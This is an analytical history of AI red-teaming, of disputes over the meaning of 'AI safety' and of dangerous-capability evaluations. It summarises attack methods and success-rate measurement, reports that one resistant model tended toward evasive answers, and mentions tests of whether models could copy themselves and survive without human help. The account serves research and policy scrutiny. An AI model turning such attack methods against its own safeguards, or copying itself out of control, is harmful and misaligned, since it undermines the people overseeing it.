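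The workers tested assistants of three sizes and four kinds, without knowing which one they were talking to. According to an automatic harmfulness score, it was harder to get harmful replies from larger assistants than from smaller ones if Anthropic had trained them with human feedback, but not if they were of the other kinds. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. One kind drafted 16 replies each time and showed the workers only the two least harmful. It resisted the attacks best, but tended to do so by giving evasive answers.

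The exercise also showed why it helps to have people attack a model. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, Anthropic had found that giving a model examples of good behaviour made its replies less toxic. The examples made no discernible difference against the crowdworkers. Ganguli and his colleagues suggest the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people are.

The workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successes, but this figure is hard to interpret because it depends on their opinions as well as on the models. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 sampled conversations, and they and the original workers often disagreed about how successful an attack had been. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Workers earned more by finishing tasks quickly, and some reused one template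 with different words filled in.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) replaced the human attackers with a language model that wrote test questions for another model. The second model's answers included leaked training data and offensive remarks about groups of people. The paper described the method as "one promising tool (among many needed)".

### Outside experts before a release

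OpenAI began engaging outside experts for red-teaming in 2022, before it released the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using them: to discover new risks, to attack safeguards, to draw on specialist knowledge and to get an independent assessment. The company chose experts to suit each product, giving priority to natural science, hacking and signs that the model might seek power for GPT-4, and to misleading pictures and bias for DALL-E 3.

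Some red-teaming had little to do with attack. Scientists tested the ability of OpenAI's o1 models to plan biology experiments. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and her colleagues call red-teaming an "umbrella term" for the methods now in use.

The experts' findings depend on which version they receive. Testing a model without safeguards can reveal the worst it might do, but customers won't use that version. If the experts test the finished product instead, they see what customers will see, but OpenAI may change it a month later and make the findings out of date.

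OpenAI also turns red-teamers' discoveries into repeatable tests. Its red team found that DALL-E 3 could produce misleading, sexual and self-harm images that its safeguards should have stopped. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write a much larger set of requests modelled on some of the team's, and had another program check the responses. Such a test can show whether a known fault has come back, but it is much less likely to uncover a kind of fault that the red team missed.

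The experts are independent in that they don't work for OpenAI, but the company chooses them, the subjects they test and the version of the model. Afterwards it decides whether their findings break its policies, and if no policy applies, it may write one. This is reasonable when the aim is to discover risks nobody foresaw, but it means such an exercise can begin without a pass mark. Ahmad and her colleagues acknowledge this gap and write that red-teaming needs to go with "externally specified thresholds".

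### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023 SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence let visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, try red-teaming AI models. The White House supported the event. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, and the models came from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

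Each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. One task was to get a model to claim a professional qualification, such as a therapist's licence. The contest's aim was much wider than breaking into a network. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told CyberScoop that the organisers wanted to understand the complicated ways people and AI affect one another.

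Over two and a half days, the contestants held more than 17,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* counts 2,702 submissions and reports that the chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into making inaccurate statements.

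This is about 16 submissions for every 100 conversations, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot will fail in ordinary use. The contestants wanted points, so they had reason to try whatever looked easiest, and nobody could mount an attack that takes a week. The finding about inaccuracies is probably more useful to ordinary users, who can receive a false answer without attacking the chatbot.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

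In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system. These flaws may be discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations or risks of misuse. The order said that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing, so such methods are common but not required.

This covers almost any organised search for faults. *Gender Shades* would arguably qualify because it looked for discriminatory outputs, although Buolamwini and Gebru did not act as adversaries. A list of sums that reveals a chatbot's weakness at arithmetic would arguably qualify too.

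The order also told the Commerce Department to produce guidelines for red-teaming, and the department's standards agency, NIST, asked the public for advice. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) read the replies for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that even companies experienced in red-teaming wanted concrete guidance on how to do it.

### Six exercises and the charge of security theatre

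Feffer and his colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, also compared six exercises that developers or organisers had called red-teaming:

| What the red team tested | Who took part | What they looked for | Examples published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gopher | Other language models | Offensive replies and leaks of private data | Some |
| Anthropic's early assistants | Crowdworkers | Anything the workers thought harmful | The whole set of attacks |
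| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Chosen experts, over several months | Dangers in science, hacking and other fields | Some |
| Microsoft's Bing Chat | Chosen experts | A broad range of problems, and at first simply what the model could do | None |
| Anthropic's Claude 2 | Chosen experts | Risks to national security | None, because Anthropic thought them too sensitive |
| Eight developers' models at DEF CON | Visitors, for 50 minutes each | Errors, privacy failures and harm to society | None at first |

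In all six cases the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but no developer decided against releasing its model. The developers may have fixed the serious problems before release, but they often published too little for an outsider to tell. Feffer and his colleagues suggest that internal teams have conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. The US Navy's submarine red team, by contrast, reported to someone who could order corrections.

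They then sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm each investigated. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Nineteen dealt only with harms that everyone would reject, such as leaking private information, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Feffer and his colleagues conclude that researchers have put undue effort into the disputed kind. This is the weakest part of their case, because a harm can be serious even when people disagree about where it begins. They count instructions for building a bomb as disputed, for example, because some people would accept them in some contexts.

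"Security theatre" is an established term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and his colleagues use it because a company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without saying who did the work, what they looked for, what they found or what changed. If officials accept the announcement as an answer to every worry about the model, red-teaming becomes a way of reassuring them. Feffer and his colleagues do not claim that all red-teaming is theatre. They chose their cases from public reports and accept that companies may do more careful work in private, but the public can't rely on work that nobody outside the company has seen.

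OpenAI's account answers part of the criticism by describing how the company chooses testers and what it does with their findings. It acknowledges that red-teaming is "not a panacea". It also notes that experts who see a model early may gain an advantage in research or business, a conflict of interest that critics might have missed. But it doesn't specify what finding would stop a release.

### The people who write the attacks

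In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) mainly examine how practitioners decide what to test. They interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate collections of adversarial prompts. Depending on their training, some interviewees saw red-teaming as open-ended exploration and others as sorting outputs into categories. Some wrote prompts from scratch, and others adapted old collections or drew on real conversations. The researchers concluded that practitioners tend to overlook who will use a model, in what setting, and how harm can build up over a long exchange.

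A model can do well on an English-only prompt collection and still fail badly in Bengali. Researchers often reuse one another's collections, so an omission in one can spread to many later tests.

Alvarado Garcia and her colleagues also draw on research into the labour involved in red-teaming. One study, by Gillespie and others, describes how working conditions, company incentives and developers' cultural assumptions affect which harms anyone tests for. Another, by Zhang and others, found that workers who prepare the prompts must make difficult judgments without clear guidance or support.

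Red-teaming can also harm the people who do it, because they have to think like abusers and read the model's replies. Ahmad and her colleagues warn of psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Anthropic warned its crowdworkers about the content and let them choose their own topics, and most who answered a survey reported enjoying the task. This is encouraging, but people who found it distressing could stop, and would then have been less likely to answer.

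### What a red team can prove

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for examples of failure as a kind of "existence proof". One successful attack shows that a particular version of a model can fail, but not how often it fails.

A red team that finds nothing has proved much less, since the 3/n limit doesn't apply to attacks that people have chosen. Even a large number of attempts can miss a lot. None of the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and his colleagues collected asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on computer programs, so the collection provides no evidence about that danger. Anthropic's own staff, attacking informally, also found a successful type of attack that was missing from the published collection.

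The results of red-teaming depend on the testers' skill, time and access. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and Anthropic could not be sure the workers knew enough to tell whether the answers would work. Ahmad and her colleagues expect this problem to grow, because testers will need more expertise to judge the answers of more capable models.

A failed attack is some evidence of a model's security if the attackers have a good record. If specialists who broke into a company's earlier models within hours spend six weeks on a new one without success, the new model is probably harder to break, though someone with a better idea may still succeed.

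### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Researchers often summarise red-teaming with an attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that they judge successful. Usually, though, they count forbidden requests rather than single attempts, and a request may count as a success if any of several tries works. Suppose that each try has a probability p of success and that the tries are independent. The probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is

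1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the success rate is 1% with one try, about 39% with 50 tries and 98% with 392. Suppose a rival company's model is twice as safe, with p at 0.5%. If the rival allows 392 tries for each request, it will report a success rate of 86%. If the first company allows only one try, it will report 1%, and its more dangerous model will look safer.

Chouldechova and her colleagues examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 tries at each request and the old one had a single try, so these figures don't show that the new method is better, though it may be.

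They also looked at a collection of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the rules would forbid. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. The study that used this collection had reported success rates of over 80% for that category on two OpenAI models and treated them as a sign of weak safeguards, but it had mostly measured the models answering questions they were arguably allowed to answer.

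Even with the same requests and the same number of tries, the result depends on who judges the replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then took 520 replies from each of two Meta models and had eight automatic judges mark them all. One of the researchers also marked them by hand, following written criteria. These are the success rates according to that researcher and two of the judges:

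| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 appears to be the safer model in the HarmBench figures and the less safe one in OpenAI's, while the researcher found little difference between the two models. HarmBench's classifier passed many replies to requests for fake news or fake reviews that the researcher had counted as harmful. OpenAI's tool flagged replies in which the model had refused to help with a bomb, apparently because they mentioned one. The researcher's marks aren't definitive either, since another person might have judged the replies differently, and the gap in the HarmBench figures could be due to chance. But all the judges assessed the same replies, so differences between the models cannot explain why the judges disagreed.

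A judge can also distort a comparison between two models when it is equally accurate on both. Each model might give 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, with the judge classifying 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it catches 45 of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 15 of the harmless ones, it reports a rate of 60%. If it catches 38 of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flags eight harmless ones, it reports 46%. Chouldechova and her colleagues give these two rates as an example. They recommend that researchers measure a judge's errors separately for each model and state what counts as success before comparing anything. Their criticism does not apply to a red team that only looks for faults and publishes no rate.

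### Whether the wider meaning helped

The wider meaning brought in doctors, lawyers, students and speakers of many languages, whom a traditional security team would probably have left out. They can recognise harms that a security engineer might miss. It also added discrimination and false information to the harms covered by work that companies were already willing to pay for. Even Feffer and his colleagues think red-teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea". *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) describes human judgment as crucial and the harms as pervasive but hard to measure, which is a good reason not to rely on automatic scores alone.

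The argument against this broader use of the term is that companies borrowed credibility from a stricter practice. "Red team" suggests skilled attackers with an objective and a sponsor who wants to know the truth. A company can now apply the term to an afternoon of crowdwork or a program that writes rude questions. But the original practice was not always strict, as the Japanese navy's rehearsal for Midway showed.

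Alvarado Garcia and her colleagues make the opposite objection, that AI red-teaming has kept too much of its military past, because red-teamers still tend to imagine harm as the work of a hostile user. A model that gives worse advice to people who write in a dialect harms them without anyone attacking it. The executive order's definition covers that case, but a team used to thinking like an enemy may not look for it.

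Leaving out the objective and the criterion causes much of the damage, but an open exercise can include both. In 2024 the organisers of the DEF CON contest redesigned it so that contestants practised reporting flaws in one model, rather than looking for single prompts that would draw embarrassing answers from several, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win money, they had to show that the public needed clearer information about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged their reports, so the developer still decided whether the outsiders' evidence was good enough.

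## Governments adopt "AI safety" and its scope is disputed (2023–2025)

At the start of 2023, "AI safety" was still a specialists' term. According to *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), for most of the previous decade a small group used it to discuss largely theoretical catastrophes, while people who studied biased algorithms or surveillance thought they worked in separate fields. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave politicians a reason to want an AI policy quickly. By the end of 2023, the British and American governments had each announced an AI Safety Institute, and officials and academics were arguing about what the term covered.

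### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited governments, companies and researchers to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

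On the first day of the AI Safety Summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint declaration (UK government press release, 2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories affirm that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They use both labels in one sentence and leave open how safety and trustworthiness are related.

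*The Bletchley Declaration* gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet partly through safety testing and evaluations. This comes close to placing the burden of proof on developers, but the governments did not specify what developers had to show or what would happen if they showed nothing.

Sunak's government also launched its AI Safety Institute. A minister described it in a statement to Parliament as a way to build the state's own ability to test AI and do safety research. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up that spring with £100 million. US Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American institute in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, the US standards agency.

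### Executive Order 14110

Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". The order used the word "safe" much more broadly. Its opening lines list fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, weakened competition and risks to national security.

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any model known at the time had used, to tell the government about the training and report the results of its red-teaming, a term the order defined loosely. Biden also told government departments to write guidance on labelling AI-generated pictures, to help landlords avoid discriminating when they use software to screen tenants,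 and to study how AI might affect jobs. In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele note that the order covered everything from intellectual property violations to chemical and nuclear threats, and complain that researchers and regulators have never defined "AI safety" consistently. The order defines "watermarking" and "model weight" but not "safe" or "trustworthy".

These subjects need different evidence, and someone who heard that a company had complied with the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" order would not know which subjects had been examined.

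President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). In another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, he told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one.

### Whether 2023 was a clinching event

A clinching event, in Rip and Voß's sense, requires people with something to offer, officials who want it, and funding that follows. Researchers who had spent years working on the dangers of advanced AI offered their expertise, as did companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak wanted Britain to become the home of AI safety regulation and needed people who knew how to test a model.

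Governments quickly created jobs and budgets for AI safety. The British taskforce's £100 million budget was many times the roughly $7 million that researchers shared after the Puerto Rico conference. Congress provided $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million for its own institute.

The theory therefore fits Bletchley better than Puerto Rico, where most of the money came from one donor. But nanotechnologists had promised governments new products, while the people at Bletchley promised to find out how dangerous some products were, and several of them sold those products. By the middle of 2025, both governments had kept their institutes but removed "safety" from the names.

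### How much the word should cover

In July 2023 *Science* published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", a short article by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They argued that companies and governments use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values.

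The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also asked for an "expansive" definition that year. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, set out the institute's four kinds of harm:

- Accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or a hiring program that discriminates by mistake.
- Misuse, such as spreading false information on purpose.
- Structural harm, such as the gradual weakening of democratic institutions.
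- Harm further up the supply chain, such as bad working conditions for the people who prepare the data.

Harris made a similar case in her London speech. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

Others thought a word with so many meanings would stop being useful. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the Bletchley signatories had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, told Albergotti that people should name the specific danger they meant, such as deepfakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for getting banks to make fair loans. He also suspected that bias researchers were widening the term to end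 efforts to prevent extinction, though he offered this only as a guess.

Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, compared AI safety with workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects American workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check that products were safe and reduce carbon emissions. He argued that no organisation could do all this, so one term should not cover it all. The conclusion doesn't follow, because one term can cover work that is divided between agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a separate agency, already checks products, and both agencies have "safety" in their names.

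His warning about politics is more persuasive. In March 2024, a few weeks after Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as Black, a panel of White House advisers discussed what AI safety should include. One attendee told him that conservatives might come to see AI safety as "woke AI", which would also damage less partisan work, such as preventing biological attacks. In their platform that summer, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. But they also said it hindered innovation, so a narrower order might also have been repealed.

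Nelson replied that nobody had widened the term. She said that academics and technology companies' "trust and safety" teams, which deal with abuse on their platforms, had always understood safety broadly, and that the British government had narrowed it to technical problems with future systems. This is not quite fair to British officials, who gave social harms less prominence but did not leave them out. As Fearnley and Habli point out, the discussion paper for the summit covered bias and disruption to jobs as well as misuse and loss of control, and the institute's description of its work included discrimination and effects on democracy.

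### Two documents that disagree about safety

In Tech Policy Press in September 2024, Victor Zhenyi Wang explained how such different people could share the term "AI safety". He called it a boundary object, a concept that Star and Griesemer had used to explain how professors and amateur collectors could cooperate on a museum.

Wang compared two American documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, has "Safe and Effective Systems" as its first principle. Wang reads this as keeping the risks of ordinary use, including discrimination, within acceptable limits. The other was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. It dealt with models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, including through deliberate misuse.

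A model could meet one standard and fail the other. If a state used a model to assess benefit claims and it wrongly refused many disabled applicants, this would breach the Blueprint's principle but be far less severe than the kind of catastrophe in SB 1047. A model that treated every applicant fairly might still help a criminal shut down a power grid.

Wang thinks the shared word "safety" let people with different worries contribute to Executive Order 14110. He also thinks it can hide disagreements. When officials describe restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as a safety measure, they combine fear of AI with fear of China, and people may forget to ask whether a worse rivalry with China would make a catastrophe more likely.

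The museum comparison fits Biden's order, since each department could carry out its part without settling what safety meant. It fits less well for evidence, because neither the Bletchley signatories nor Biden's officials had anything like the museum's rules for recording specimens, and a bias audit was of little use to someone worried about biological weapons.

### Fearnley and Habli on concept creep

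Wang described the disagreement as it stood in 2024. Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York use Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual widening of a concept of harm, to explain how it arose.

Fearnley and Habli start from the older, narrower concept of safety in safety engineering, where a system is safe if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the acceptable level depends on the industry and the use. Only harm to human health, property or the environment counts. Health traditionally meant death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Engineers also considered milder mental effects when these could cause an accident, such as fatigue in a pilot reading a cluttered cockpit display.

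The paper gives three reasons for choosing this baseline. Many writers already describe AI safety as an extension of safety engineering. International standards for electronic safety systems and for cars use a similar definition, so companies have experience applying it. And safety engineers largely agree on what "safety" means, which makes later changes easier to see.

From there, they argue, safety crept horizontally to cover systemic injustice, such as hiring software that reproduces racial discrimination, and existential risk, which includes both human extinction and a future in which people survive but no longer control their own affairs. They attribute the change mainly to the technology. Engineers could list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail because it was largely closed off from the rest of society, but a chatbot talks to millions of people about anything they like.

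The meaning of "safety" also expanded to include milder harms. Researchers have proposed testing whether chatbots damage users' emotional wellbeing, and some want safety benchmarks to cover offensive language. Fearnley and Habli cite a study by Qiu and colleagues in which users' mental health deteriorated in over 34% of cases. They call the users "participants", but Qiu and colleagues used a language model to simulate them, so the study doesn't show how often this happens to real people. Fearnley and Habli also quote the EU AI Act's ban on systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the 2021 proposal. The adopted version requires "significant harm", so it is weaker evidence that lawmakers have lowered the threshold.

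Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the creep was good overall, but they see two benefits. People who assess risks may now consider a system's effects on society as well as its technical faults. Because readers can no longer assume that "safe" refers to physical injury, developers who write safety cases may also have to state which harms they mean, though only if somebody insists on it.

The problems they describe include disputes over who belongs to the field and uncertainty over who is responsible for what. If safety includes every desirable quality, a company can also present a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli conclude that the concept could become "operationally meaningless" if everything is a safety issue, but that the old engineering definition might miss serious harm. They ask everyone to be explicit about what they mean by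 safety.

### Where the measuring starts

Their finding depends heavily on the baseline. The people who made "AI safety" the name of a field did not come from safety engineering. Yampolskiy borrowed the word "safety" from engineers in 2010, but he was worried about superintelligent machines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people have always used the phrase mainly for catastrophes. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) likewise trace the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

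If measurement starts with them, the result changes:

| Subject | Starting from safety engineering | Starting from the first AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | New kind of harm | There from the beginning |
| Discrimination and damage to democracy | New kind of harm | New kind of harm |
| Users' emotional wellbeing | Milder harm | Milder harm |
| Ordinary accidents with robots and software | There from the beginning | Milder harm, prominent from about 2016 |

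Existential risk therefore looks like a later addition only to safety engineers. People who worried about extinction could say that the engineers' concerns, such as crashes and faulty sensors, were added later. Nelson's history has a third starting point, and by that account the term hasn't widened at all, but few people studying bias called their work "AI safety" at the time.

Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. A difference between two professions does not show that a concept has changed over time. Psychologists have tested for concept creep by tracking the same words through decades of journal abstracts. Fearnley and Habli instead rely on well-chosen examples, mostly from the 2020s, and do not count how often "safety" referred to each kind of harm from year to year. They show convincingly that the word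 now covers more in AI than in engineering, but not when its meaning broadened or that AI researchers ever used the narrower meaning.

### The case for including every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems should count as AI safety. They compare this definition with one limited to catastrophes from future systems and another limited to the methods of safety engineering.

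They first argue that the broad definition best explains why existing work belongs together. Most technical research in the field uses present-day models and would help against several kinds of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both, so it would be odd to put the two problems in different fields. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would seek power, which has been central to the field from the start.

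The second, practical argument is that funders and governments can expect to prevent more harm if they choose projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent than if they first rule out some harms or methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two papers that report similar, equally good experiments on a current model. Under the catastrophic definition, only the paper whose authors say the results will apply to more powerful systems counts as AI safety. The definition thus favours people who already share the field's fears. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that companies stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams.

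Their definition does not cover research on whether a government may legitimately let software make certain decisions, nor work on compensating victims or using AI to improve democracy.

The most serious objection is that work on preventing catastrophes would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and that funders will still choose it if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect it doesn't, in which case they think the money should go elsewhere.

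This answer is logically sound, but it assumes that funders can compare the two. A funder can estimate how many people a biased hiring program has harmed, but nobody can measure the probability that a future system will cause human extinction, and a small change in the guessed probability could reverse the ranking. Funders who must justify their spending with measurable results would tend to choose the harm they can count, even if the other were larger. A specialised field can protect work whose value is hard to demonstrate, which is a good reason to keep a separate name for research on catastrophes, though the name doesn't have to be "AI safety".

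### What the research is about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, instead examined what researchers had published. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". By the time they finished searching on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, they had found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following references to and from 11 influential papers. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with making it safe, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, about one in seven.

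They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail because some training pictures have the wrong labels. Other groups covered systems that nobody can monitor properly, systems that learn by trying dangerous actions, and deliberate attacks. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, and work on machines that rewrite their own code or tamper with their rewards.

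Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and that people should not equate it with preventing extinction. They want existential risk to remain part of the field, but they worry that researchers who reject the arguments for existential risk will feel excluded, or will resist safety measures because they associate them with predictions of doom.

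The review shows that much research on reliable AI existed before governments took up the label. It is weaker evidence about what "AI safety" meant, because its results depended heavily on the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so a paper on noisy labels can match the search even if its authors do not consider themselves AI safety researchers. The review also left out, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, web forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, which is where people worried about extinction did much of their writing. These omissions also matter for the argument about creep, because Fearnley and Habli cite the review to support their baseline.

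### How far apart the two literatures are

Roytburg and Miller tested whether researchers on bias and on catastrophe were writing papers together, as would be expected if "AI safety" had become a common project. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the results, which left 6,442 relevant papers. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) both.

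They then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and reported that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one camp. Their other figures reveal what this percentage leaves out. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. For every collaboration between the camps, there were therefore

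0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 within safety

0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics

and the share that stayed within a camp was

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation must exclude the 2,328 of 4,564 authors (51%) who had published on both subjects.

Authors who kept to one subject still collaborated within their own camp more often than chance would predict, since random pairing would have kept only about half of their collaborations there. But half of the field's regular authors have some connection with both sides, so it is misleading to describe the whole field as split. That connection may be slight, since an author needed only one keyword from the other list to count as mixed. The keywords can also exaggerate the divide, because research into why a model gave a particular answer may be called "interpretability" in one camp and "transparency"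 in the other.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two sides. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from how scientists generally collaborate, with a few prolific authors linking many others, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

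## Evaluations become the main evidence about frontier models (2023–2026)

While officials and academics argued over what "AI safety" covered, developers had to decide whether particular models were safe enough to release, and they came to rely mainly on evaluations. Most earlier evaluations had ranked models against one another, so a developer with a low score lost some prestige and perhaps some customers. From 2023, companies also began to promise that they would delay a model or protect it more heavily if its evaluations produced certain results.

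### Tests that could hold up a release

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out how such evaluations might work. It covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It excludes harm from models that do an important job incompetently and from AI's slower effects on politics and the economy, because tests of a single model reveal little about either.

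Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to test both what a model is capable of, such as hacking, deceiving people or helping to make weapons, and its propensity to use those capabilities for harm. A model may know how to write a computer virus and still reliably refuse to do it. They recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it had harmful aims of its own. They expected propensity to be harder to test, because good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

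Under their plan, a developer tests smaller models before training a large one, then tests the large one during training and again before release. If a result is worrying, the developer can postpone the release, change the training, build a weaker model or restrict access to the finished one. Outside researchers and independent auditors also run tests. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether the models could copy themselves and survive without human help.

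Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading companies followed with similar frameworks, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts. These frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use them. The company can still release such a model once it has added the safeguards. In the United States, these commitments were voluntary.

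A threshold of this kind is stated in words, so someone has to decide which test scores count as "significant" help, and in each of these frameworks the developer made that decision.

### What low and high scores support

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Evaluators therefore give it an easier task that any model able to give such help would also be able to do. The reasoning goes like this:

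1. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon could also answer these questions about laboratory problems.
2. This model can't answer them.
3. Therefore it couldn't guide a novice.

If the model does answer the questions, the second step is false and the argument fails. That doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. Swimming the English Channel requires being able to float, but most people who can float couldn't swim it.

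Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose that 10% of models of a certain kind are dangerous, that 95% of the dangerous ones pass the test, and that 60% of the harmless ones pass too. The probability that a model is dangerous after it fails is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 1.4%

and after it passes it is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 15%

Failing cuts the risk to about a seventh of what it was. Passing raises it by only half.

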